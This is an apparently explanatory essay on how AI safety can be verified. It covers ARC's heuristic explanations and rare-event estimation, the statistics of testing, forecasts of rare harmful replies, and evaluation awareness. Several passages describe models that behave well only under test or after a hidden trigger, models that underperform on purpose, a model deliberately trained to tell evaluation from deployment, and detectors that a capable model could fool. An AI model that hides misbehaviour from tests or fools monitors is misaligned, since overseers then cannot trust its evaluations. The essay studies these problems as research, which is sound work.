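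Suppose, for example, that a network gives the right answer as long as 100 errors add up to less than 0.5, and each error is either +0.01 or −0.01. In the worst case the errors add up to 1, so a proof has to show that enough of them cancel out. If their signs are independent, like coin tosses, the total reaches 0.5 only about once in 3.5 million cases.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two later papers on compact proofs and presents the method as a general test of explanations, since a better account of how a network works should allow a shorter proof of a tighter bound. The original experiment supports this, because among proofs of similar length, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the researchers' description more closely. But those networks had one layer and performed one simple task, and the researchers suggested that future work might have to settle for guarantees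 about the typical case.

### Why proof may be too strict

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. A proof has to bound every possible interaction between the parts of a network, including those irrelevant to the behaviour in question. In an image classifier, for example, researchers may find a neuron that responds to curves and feeds a later curve-detecting neuron. To prove anything about the later neuron, they would also have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the signal. In practice, they assume there is no such neuron unless someone finds one.

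It is also hard to prove that something has no structure. As far as anyone can tell, each of the ten digits makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but nobody has proved it. People believe it because they know of no reason for π to favour one digit over another. The errors in a large network may be harmless because they too lack structure, in which case there may be no short proof that they are harmless.

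### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians often estimate what they cannot prove by treating two facts as unrelated unless they know of a connection. Paul Christiano and two colleagues tried to formalize this "presumption of independence" in a 2022 paper. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* mentions the familiar case of twin primes, which are pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13.

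Near a large number $n$, about one number in $\ln n$ is prime. If the primality of $n$ and of $n+2$ were unrelated, both would be prime with a frequency of about $1/(\ln n)^2$, which adds up to about 6,200 pairs below a million. But they are related, because $n+2$ is odd whenever $n$ is, and this doubles the estimate to about 12,500. Taking divisibility by 3 into account lowers it to about 9,400, and doing the same for every other prime gives about 8,250, compared with the true number of 8,169.

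So the method works very well here, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes. But an incomplete explanation can give a worse estimate than no explanation. The observation about odd numbers is correct, yet it moved the estimate further from the truth.

ARC calls an estimate of this kind a heuristic explanation. Explicit rules produce the number, as in a proof, but on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out. The result is defeasible, meaning that people must revise it if they find more structure. ARC produced a heuristic explanation for the transformers that pick the largest of four numbers by estimating the errors that the proofs had bounded. The estimated accuracy was much closer to the true figure than the proved bounds were, but an estimate, unlike a proved lower bound, can be too high.

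### Surprise accounting

ARC also proposed a way to measure how much an explanation explains, which it calls surprise accounting. An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a correct guess about one coin toss is worth one bit. The measure has two parts:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The surprise of the explanation counts the facts in it that just happen to be true. The surprise given the explanation reflects how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who accepts the explanation.

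ARC illustrates this with a circuit that takes eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, and combines them through AND, OR and NOT gates. Its two halves use the same eight inputs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

Without an explanation, each output is like a coin toss, so 256 outputs of TRUE have a surprise of 256 bits.

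One can then notice that the final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Specifying this takes one bit, since the gate could equally have been an AND. The surprise of the outputs falls to $256 \log_2(1/0.75)$, or about 106.25 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each gate input in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. In each of the eight first-layer pairs, exactly one partner passes through a NOT gate, and in each of the seven later pairs, either both do or neither does. These 15 coincidences take 15 bits to specify. They imply that first-layer partners are always opposite, a correlation of −1. If an AND gate is paired with an OR gate, the correlation carries over to the next layer, and if both gates are the same type, it disappears. Nobody has noticed a pattern in the gate types yet, so the two cases count as equally likely and the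 correlation halves at every layer, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. This raises the probability of TRUE to $0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.125 = 0.78125$.

The last pattern is that every AND gate in the top half has an OR gate as its partner, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, so noticing this adds seven more bits. By De Morgan's laws, the bottom half is then the exact negation of the top half. One half always outputs TRUE, so the final OR gate does too, and no surprise remains.

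| Structure noticed so far | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates saves less than a tenth of a bit by itself, but the complete explanation depends on it. An algorithm that searched for explanations one small improvement at a time might easily stop before reaching the complete one. The complete explanation is also a proof, though surprise accounting doesn't require it to be.

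ARC knows that 23 bits is about as low as the total surprise can go because it built the circuit by negating a random half. Nobody knows the minimum for a trained network, so ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

### Events too rare to sample

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, has since said that it was never clear to ARC why an explanation should have to meet such standards. In his 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, he proposed judging an explanation by whether it helps an algorithm predict what a network will do. ARC is most interested in predicting very rare events.

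ARC's *Competing with sampling* imagines a catastrophe detector $C$, which examines a model's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. If the inputs $x$ come from a distribution $D$, the probability that the model $M$ causes a catastrophe is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[C(M(x))].$$

The obvious way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to run the model on many random inputs and count how many cause one. If the probability is one in a billion, a billion runs will produce about one catastrophe, and a million runs will probably produce none.

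Such tiny probabilities matter because they can grow when circumstances change. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could forge newspapers from 2032, but a capable model might spot inconsistencies. If the testers randomly guessed the details they didn't know, such as the president's name, a tiny fraction of the forgeries might be convincing, but sampling would almost certainly miss them. An algorithm that examined the weights might find three neurons that together trigger the bad behaviour, even if nobody could produce an input that activated all three.

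ARC works out a simplified version with numbers. Suppose $C$ returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, each has a probability of one in a million, and people understand the model well enough to know that the conditions are independent. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[C(M(x))] = 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Roughly estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, while estimating the final probability directly would take about $10^{18}$.

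The saving in samples depends on the three conditions being independent. Suppose one unusual phrase in the input makes all three true, and nothing else makes any of them true. Then the real probability is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. Someone who assumes independence without establishing it could make this error, and 3 million samples might not reveal it.

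### The matching sampling principle

Since 2025, ARC has organised its research around a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that for every type of network, there is an algorithm that estimates the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The algorithm would take as input the network's weights and a short explanation of their structure.

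To state this in symbols, let $M_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$, and split its input into a context $c$ and a remainder $x$. Let $\pi$ be the explanation, which may be about as long as the list of weights. The algorithm $\mathbb{G}$ also receives a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and may take about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network. It has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

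The left side is the algorithm's average squared error, and the right side is the average squared error from taking $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the algorithm has to be as accurate as taking 10,000 samples. Without the context, the explanation could simply contain the answer, but it is too short to contain the answers for all possible contexts.

ARC also requires the algorithm to be "mechanistic", a condition it cannot yet state formally. Roughly, the algorithm may not assume that inputs it hasn't checked resemble those it has. Suppose a network with $2^n$ possible inputs outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs, and the only available explanation gives an average output of 0. Sampling estimates the average as 1. A mechanistic algorithm returns $100/2^n$, because nothing in that explanation implies that the other inputs also give 1. If the network really does always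 output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, and the algorithm may return 1 once it has that explanation. The condition is meant for networks that behave well on every test input and differently elsewhere.

The case for the conjecture is mostly intuitive. A circuit with 100 binary inputs might look as if it should output 1 half of the time but do so only 49% of the time. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. ARC argues that a difference too large for chance must have a cause. Perhaps two parts of the circuit share some inputs, and the explanation can include this fact. Or perhaps only ten inputs affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The explanation can then list those ten inputs, and the algorithm can try every combination, which gives the exact answer in about a tenth as many runs as sampling.

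Because an explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, ARC also proposes a stronger version of the conjecture, in which a second algorithm observes the network's training and builds the explanation during it, taking about as long as the training itself. This could double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

### Networks with random weights

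In May 2026 ARC reported its clearest success so far. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron feeds all the neurons in the next layer. The weights were random, as they are before training. The task was to estimate a particular network's average output when its inputs follow a normal distribution.

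When the input to a single ReLU neuron follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a formula gives the neuron's exact average output, $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random samples would usually be within about 0.01 of this.

In later layers the distributions are no longer exactly normal, so the researchers track the departures with numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, which describe how pairs of neurons vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order describe relationships among larger groups of neurons and are all zero for a normal distribution. The method, cumulant propagation, computes each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, up to some maximum order $K$, without running the network on any input. A larger $K$ is usually more accurate but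 takes more computation.

For a network of fixed depth with $n$ neurons per layer and an error tolerance of $\varepsilon$, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to only $n/\varepsilon^2$, so its advantage grows with the width of the network. The theorem covers typical random weights and small $\varepsilon$. It also assumes that each neuron applies a polynomial instead of ReLU, though the researchers expect they can extend it.

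The experiments used ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, the best algorithms had roughly a thousandth of the squared error of sampling for the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, their squared error was 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling's. With eight, they did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. Wider networks should restore the advantage, but nobody knows whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as networks become very deep.

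The method did even better on rare events. The researchers replaced the network's last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output became a small probability. They compared their algorithm with sampling that used a similar amount of computation, which allowed 5,695 samples, so an event rarer than about one in 5,695 would probably not appear. The algorithm's typical error was still below 30% for events a hundred times rarer, about one in 570,000.

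These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise the code. This is probably the easiest of the limitations to remove.

ARC has since launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes, according to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. The second phase, which accepts entries until 17 October 2026, uses networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The networks in both phases are deeper than those in the paper's experiments, which had at most 12 hidden layers, so the contest focuses on a known weakness.

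### Trained networks

Safety questions concern trained networks, since a network with random weights has no skills. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, which can make particular high-order relationships among neurons important. Cumulant propagation discards most of these relationships, so it could miss the structure that produces a trained network's behaviour. ARC compares its project to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and the missing inductive step is a way to update the explanation after each step of training.

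In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on networks with a very wide hidden layer and trained weights only in the second layer, but it hadn't fully solved even this case.

In an earlier experiment with trained transformers, methods that don't use a network's internal values worked better. Hilton and a visiting researcher, Gabriel Wu, took small language models with one, two or four layers and tested methods for estimating how often a model would rate a given token, such as "tree", as the most probable output. They chose tokens at random from those for which the true answer was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each method enough computing power for about 100,000 runs.

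Their best method based on internal values split the numbers in the model's last hidden layer into two parts and treated the parts as independent. It could then combine each sample's first part with every sample's second part, turning $n$ samples into $n^2$ artificial ones. This beat plain sampling, but did worse than importance sampling, which changes the inputs so that the rare event happens more often and then corrects for the change. Hilton thinks methods that use a network's structure should eventually do better, because a hidden trigger may be impossible to find by trying inputs. ARC has not yet published a result that supports this for trained language models.

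Christiano (2026) writes in *Returning to ARC* that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard, and that success with the models in its *AlgZoo*, which have fewer than 1,500 parameters, would be a huge milestone. He thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but less than 50% likely that finding one is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

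### Objections

Even if ARC succeeds with trained networks, a heuristic explanation could be wrong, and the estimate would not show by how much. Under the matching sampling principle, estimates need to be accurate only on average, so an individual estimate could be far off. For common events, developers could compare the estimate with ordinary tests, and a clear disagreement would show that the explanation had missed something. This check would not work for an event with a probability of one in a trillion, because neither the estimate nor the tests would reveal a problem, even if the explanation was incomplete.

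Results in cryptography suggest that some hidden structure cannot be found efficiently, even by someone who has the whole program. ARC proposes recording structure as training creates it, instead of recovering it from the finished weights. This might work for the company that trains a model, but it would not help an outside evaluator who receives only the weights.

Another objection is that ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Hilton says ARC's researchers can confidently classify most algorithms as mechanistic or not, but concedes that the concept isn't yet precise enough for outsiders to apply. The results on random networks still hold, because anyone can measure an algorithm's error and running time, but nobody can prove or refute the general conjecture while one of its conditions remains informal.

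ARC also expects that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, so it wants an algorithm to use the explanation on their behalf. Asked about chess programs, Christiano says that such an algorithm would give a lower probability of winning in the games where a program plays badly on purpose, but would never report that the program isn't trying to win. Likewise, if an assistant has deleted a folder, the algorithm might estimate how likely the assistant is to delete another one tomorrow, but it would not tell the owner why the assistant deleted the first.

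Finally, the method estimates how often a detector returns 1, so somebody still has to build the detector. ARC suggests assembling one from existing language models, but acknowledges that a model more capable than the detector could learn to fool it. One reader of Christiano's post objected that no fact about a network's weights determines what counts as acceptable behaviour. This is the specification gap, which ARC's method doesn't close. *A Mike's-Eye View*, written by an ARC researcher, calls the question of what to align AI systems to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

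To estimate how often an assistant gives dangerous advice, the algorithm would also need data on what people ask. ARC is willing to rely on samples of these questions because nobody has optimised them to look harmless, whereas training does optimise a model to look good. But a developer with a collection of real questions and a reliable detector of dangerous replies could run the assistant on the questions and count them. If one reply in a thousand is dangerous, the developer will find that by counting, and ARC's method would add little. The method would be valuable for dangerous replies too rare to appear in the count.

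## What can testing and statistics establish?

Counting dangerous replies in a random sample gives a good estimate of their rate if they are common enough to appear in the sample. If a developer checks the assistant's replies to 10,000 randomly chosen real questions and finds 20 dangerous ones, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.12% to 0.31%. This requires no proof or knowledge of the weights. However, finding no dangerous replies would not show that the assistant never gives them.

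### The rule of three

Suppose each test has the same probability $p$ of producing a dangerous reply, independently of the others. Then $n$ tests all come out clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

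If an assistant gives no dangerous replies in n independent tests sampled from real use, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of dangerous replies is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 tests, the bound is 0.03%. If people use the assistant a billion times a day, that bound allows up to about 300,000 dangerous replies a day. Lowering it to one a day would take three billion tests without a failure.

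The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. The rule shows only that higher rates are implausible, because at a higher rate fewer than one in 20 such series of tests would find no failures.

### Lessons from flight software

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. A computer that just meets this requirement fails on average once in $10^{10}$ hours. Testers with one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure, and testers with 10,000 copies would still expect to wait 114 years.

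Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement still takes too long. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend had continued, the program would have met the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how long a system is likely to keep working. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, a system that has run for a time $t_0$ without failing will run for a further time $t$ with probability

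$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A system that has run for some time without failure therefore has only an even chance of running as long again without one. By this formula, an assistant that has passed 10,000 tests without giving a dangerous reply has an even chance of giving one within its next 10,000 uses. At a billion uses a day, that takes less than a second, and the chance of getting through the first day without a dangerous reply is about one in 100,000. Other ways of representing ignorance about a system's reliability give different figures, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that under none of them can testers observe enough to establish the reliability that critical systems require.

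Stronger conclusions need evidence from outside the tests, and there is little of it for software. An engineer who has loaded a bridge with 100 tonnes can be confident that it will carry 50. Software doesn't have this kind of continuity, so a language model may answer a question safely but fail when the user changes one word. A development method's good track record doesn't add much either. If all we know is that the method has produced $n$ safe systems out of $n$, the probability that the next one is safe is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is only 6/7 after five successes.

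These arguments treat the program as a black box, so they apply equally to a language model. One advantage an assistant has over a flight computer is that developers can test many copies at once and faster than people would use them. A company that can answer a billion questions a day could run three billion tests in three days.

Judging the replies is harder. No team of doctors could read three billion of them. A second AI model could, but it might miss the subtle errors the assistant makes. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem with programs that separate teams write for the same task. The programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so running them side by side improves reliability much less than it would if their failures were independent.

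A clean test record also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Retraining may introduce new failures, just as a bug fix may, and testers can rule them out only by testing again from the start.

### Forecasts from near misses

The same prompt can draw different replies on different tries, so a test that records only whether one reply was dangerous doesn't show how likely a dangerous reply was. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures each prompt's "elicitation probability", its chance of drawing the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that has never drawn the behaviour may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, and measurements from many such prompts can be used to estimate how high the probability is likely to be for the worst prompts.

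Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. Under fairly general conditions, the extreme values of a random quantity follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called a Gumbel distribution, which for large $n$ gives

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}.$$

They estimate the constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten highest-scoring prompts in the tests. In practice, this means that the exponent in the probability shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. In the following invented example, that factor is two-thirds:

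| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ | Measured |
| 1,000 | $10^{-4}$ | Measured |
| 10,000 | $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7% | Forecast |

The researchers tried this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models (the versions before training as assistants). The prompts asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, in most experiments the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence rather than of harmful replies in general.

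When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. In a smaller experiment closer to real conditions, the researchers generated full replies with Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for telltale words. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast when the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

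So the method gives a rough warning rather than a guarantee. The experiments never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, but real deployments are often far more than 1,000 times larger than the tests. The method also depends on near misses. If a model gives dangerous replies only after a secret phrase, its replies to prompts without the phrase may show no trace of the problem. Hilton's hypothetical model that misbehaves in 2032 is such a case, and ARC hopes to catch it by calculating from the weights.

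### Guaranteed bounds for one prompt

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to compute a sound lower bound on the probability that a model will give a harmful reply to a single prompt. Like BEAVER, the method searches the tree of possible replies, but it looks specifically for harmful ones. It first compares the model's internal values on examples of harmful and harmless replies, then explores the branches that most resemble the harmful examples and are reasonably probable.

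A checker examines each partial reply. When it finds a harmful one, the algorithm adds the exact probability of that branch to a running total. Assuming that a reply stays harmful once it becomes harmful, the total can never exceed the true probability of a harmful reply, even if the comparison of internal values misdirected the search.

The researchers tested Microsoft's Phi-4 and two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, they asked the smallest model for the ingredients of an explosive. None of about 70 ordinary samples was harmful, so the 95% confidence interval for the probability of a harmful reply was 0 to 4.9%. (The interval is two-sided, so its upper end is about $3.7/n$ instead of $3/n$.) With the same budget of 1,000 generated tokens, the search showed that this probability was at least $5.95 \times 10^{-7}$, or about one reply in 1.7 million.

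That is impressive for so little computation, but the true probability could still be anywhere in a range whose top is about 80,000 times its bottom. The search can prove that a model sometimes gives harmful replies, but not that a model is safe, because a lower bound of zero is compatible with any failure rate. The checker in this experiment was also only a list of three phrases, so it would have counted a refusal that named an ingredient as harmful.

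### Questions the tests leave out

Every estimate of a failure rate in use assumes that the tests resemble that use. Suppose a share $s$ of real questions are of a kind missing from the tests, such as questions in a language that nobody tried. If all those replies could be dangerous, the upper bound on the overall rate is

$$(1-s)\,\frac{3}{n} + s.$$

With $s = 1\%$ and 10,000 clean tests, this comes to about 1.03%, or ten million dangerous replies a day. A million clean tests would lower it only to 1.0003%. Littlewood and Strigini observed the same problem with operating systems. A system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and nobody knew how to use measurements from one site to predict reliability at the other.

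Some users also search for failures on purpose. If one prompt in a million gets past an assistant's training, ordinary users will rarely find it, but an attacker can start from a wording that nearly works and keep improving it. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt in this way. Repeating the same prompt may also be enough. According to Nazeri and colleagues' lower bound, someone who kept sending their explosives prompt would have at least an even chance of getting a harmful reply within about 1.2 million attempts.

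Developers can reduce both problems by collecting more varied questions and hiring people to attack the model. But the rule of three doesn't apply to these attacks, because the attackers' prompts aren't a random sample. If the attackers find no failures, developers learn only that those people didn't find any with the methods they used.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It contains 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each transcript, a model answered up to five questions about the transcript's origin, and the score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

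The researchers report a measure called AUROC, the probability that a random test transcript gets a higher score than a random transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

These figures depend on the choice of transcripts. All the models tended to classify conversations written by Claude models as real use, and which model wrote a conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues partly corrected for this. The tests are also mostly short questions and answers, while real use includes more long coding sessions, so the models may partly be recognising the type of task. The benchmark measures models' ability to tell tests from real use, but it doesn't show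 whether they use that ability when nobody asks them to.

Other researchers look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of internal values, could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because its outputs so often stated that it was being tested.

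A model's remarks about being tested reveal only some of the cases in which it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a web summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that internal values suggested the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts. The model showed clear internal signs of suspicion in 6.8% of turns, but it both showed those signs and mentioned a suspicion in only 0.3% of all turns. A person reading only the text would have missed more than 90% of the turns with clear internal signs.

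Measures of test recognition don't always agree. In May 2026 Anthropic reported some worrying hints that Claude Opus 4.8 recognised tests, with apparently modest effects on its behaviour. According to *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on that report, the model mentioned tests more often than its recent predecessors on one measure and less often on a second, and Anthropic believed the second measure was wrong. In June Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models.

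The best evidence about behaviour comes from intervening in the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the internal values associated with recognising a test. The model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions from the companies deploying it, while most other results hardly changed. Ordinary tests may therefore make this model look somewhat safer than it is. But Anthropic offers another explanation, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the suspicion would also protect real users, and suppressing it would make the model look less safe than it is.

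### The indistinguishability argument

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that behavioural tests cannot in general separate an aligned model from one that only behaves well under test. Let $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$ be the probability that model $\theta$ takes action $a$, given the conversation so far, $h$, and any signs of a test, $z$. The theorem has three assumptions:

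1. Testers observe behaviour in only finitely many situations.
2. A model's behaviour may depend on $z$.
3. Two models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, behave identically in every situation the testers observe and differently in others.

The probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities of the testers' messages and the model's actions, averaged over the possible signs of a test. Since $\theta$ and $\theta'$ choose each action with the same probability under test, both produce every record with the same probability, so no analysis of the records can do better than guessing at telling them apart.

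The theorem is correct, but its third assumption contains nearly all of the conclusion. Such a pair of models could exist even if neither could recognise a test, because finitely many tests always leave some inputs untried. Recognition matters when testers draw their questions at random from real use. A large difference in failure rates will then eventually show up in the tests, unless the model can recognise them, in which case it may never show up.

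Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. In the tests, the safe path always had guardrails, but in simulated use they were present only half the time. One agent always avoided the lava, while the other took a risky shortcut whenever there were few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs each, the first agent failed in 0.009% of tests and the second in 0.008%, but in simulated use the first failed in 0.024% of runs and the second in 48.381%. The second agent can behave this way without any concept of being tested, because it only has to respond to something that differs between tests and use.

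To show that a language model can behave this way, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B to output one label when its instructions said it was being evaluated and another when they said it was in use. The model output the right label every time when the instructions used the wording from its training. When he paraphrased them, it output the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and neither label in about two-thirds.

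Santos-Grueiro takes the paraphrasing result as further evidence that tests reveal little. I think it also shows that varying the tests can help, since any tester who had reworded the instructions would have noticed something was wrong. More capable models may be harder to catch, because they can recognise tests from many cues.

He also argues that ordinary training doesn't reliably exclude such models, since about 1,500 examples were enough to produce one. But he trained this model deliberately, so the experiment shows that such a model is possible, but not how often training produces one by accident.

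### Making tests harder to recognise

Santos-Grueiro also derives a bound that suggests a remedy. Let $V$ be the largest difference between the probability of any event under test and its probability in use, and let $I(Z;R)$ be the information that the available signs give about whether a conversation is a test. Then

$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}.$$

If the signs carry no information, the model must behave the same way in both settings. A related bound is easier to apply. If tests and real conversations are equally common and the best possible guesser is right a share $q$ of the time, then $V \le 2q-1$. Even if tests were so realistic that this guesser was right only 51% of the time, failure rates could still differ by up to two percentage points, or 20 million replies a day. The difference would be that large only if the model made full use of the faint signs, but realism alone cannot guarantee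 that failures that are rare in tests will also be rare in real conversations.

### Evidence from inside the model

The theorem applies only to inputs and outputs, so it does not limit testers who examine the model's internals. Two models that give the same replies under test may compute them differently, and a model's weights determine how it will behave even in situations that were not tested.

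But a difference in weights is not informative by itself, because two equally safe models also have different weights. Testers need to know which differences lead to harm. If they record only some internal values during tests, two models may match on those values as well and still behave differently later. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current tools are good enough to prevent this.

Developers can also monitor real use. If they check a random sample of conversations afterwards, and nothing in a conversation indicates whether it will be checked, the model has no way to behave differently in the ones they check. This measures the rate of dangerous advice directly, but only after users have received it, and someone still has to judge the replies. The rule of three still applies. A developer who checked 10,000 conversations a day for a year and found no dangerous reply could put the upper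 bound at about 800 dangerous replies a day, provided that neither the model nor its users had changed during the year.

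## Can a model's behaviour be explained by its internal mechanism?

A mechanistic explanation describes a model's behaviour in terms of the parts of its computation and how they interact. Such an explanation could show testers which internal differences matter. In the case of the deleted folder, it would identify which parts led the assistant to delete the folder and what each contributed.

The full list of the network's additions and multiplications is correct but far too long to help the folder's owner. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) places this list at the level of implementation, but most people want to know the algorithm those operations carry out, or the problem the algorithm solves. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), networks consist entirely of mathematics and code, so they are hard to predict less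 because theory fails to match reality than because they are hard to understand. A useful explanation has to be short enough to follow, and such an explanation may not exist.

### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do at step $n$ is to work through all the earlier steps. His best-known examples are elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. At each step, each cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns a new colour to each combination, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules.

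Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. Starting from a single black cell, the rows form nested triangles, and a formula gives the colour of any cell. The cell $k$ places to the right of the start is black in row $n$ exactly when $n+k$ is even and the binomial coefficient

$$\binom{n}{(n+k)/2}$$

is odd. For row one billion, this takes about 30 comparisons of binary digits per cell. Working through all the rows would take about $10^{18}$ updates.

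Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. A cell takes the opposite colour to its left neighbour if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black, and otherwise it copies its left neighbour. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the first rows are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001, and the later ones look random. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten note in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) that nobody knows a shortcut for computing its cells.

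There might still be a shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, tried to define what it would mean for a computation to have none. They thought it too strict to require every program to pass through exactly the same rows, because a program could work with slightly altered rows and correct only the last. In their definition, roughly, a function $f$ is irreducible if every program that computes $f(n)$ must produce, in order, data from which $f(1), f(2), \dots$ could each be computed quickly. They proved that no program can compute such a function faster than by going through its values one by one. But nobody has proved that rule 30, or any other function, meets the definition. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, calls the existence of irreducible functions an open mathematical problem.

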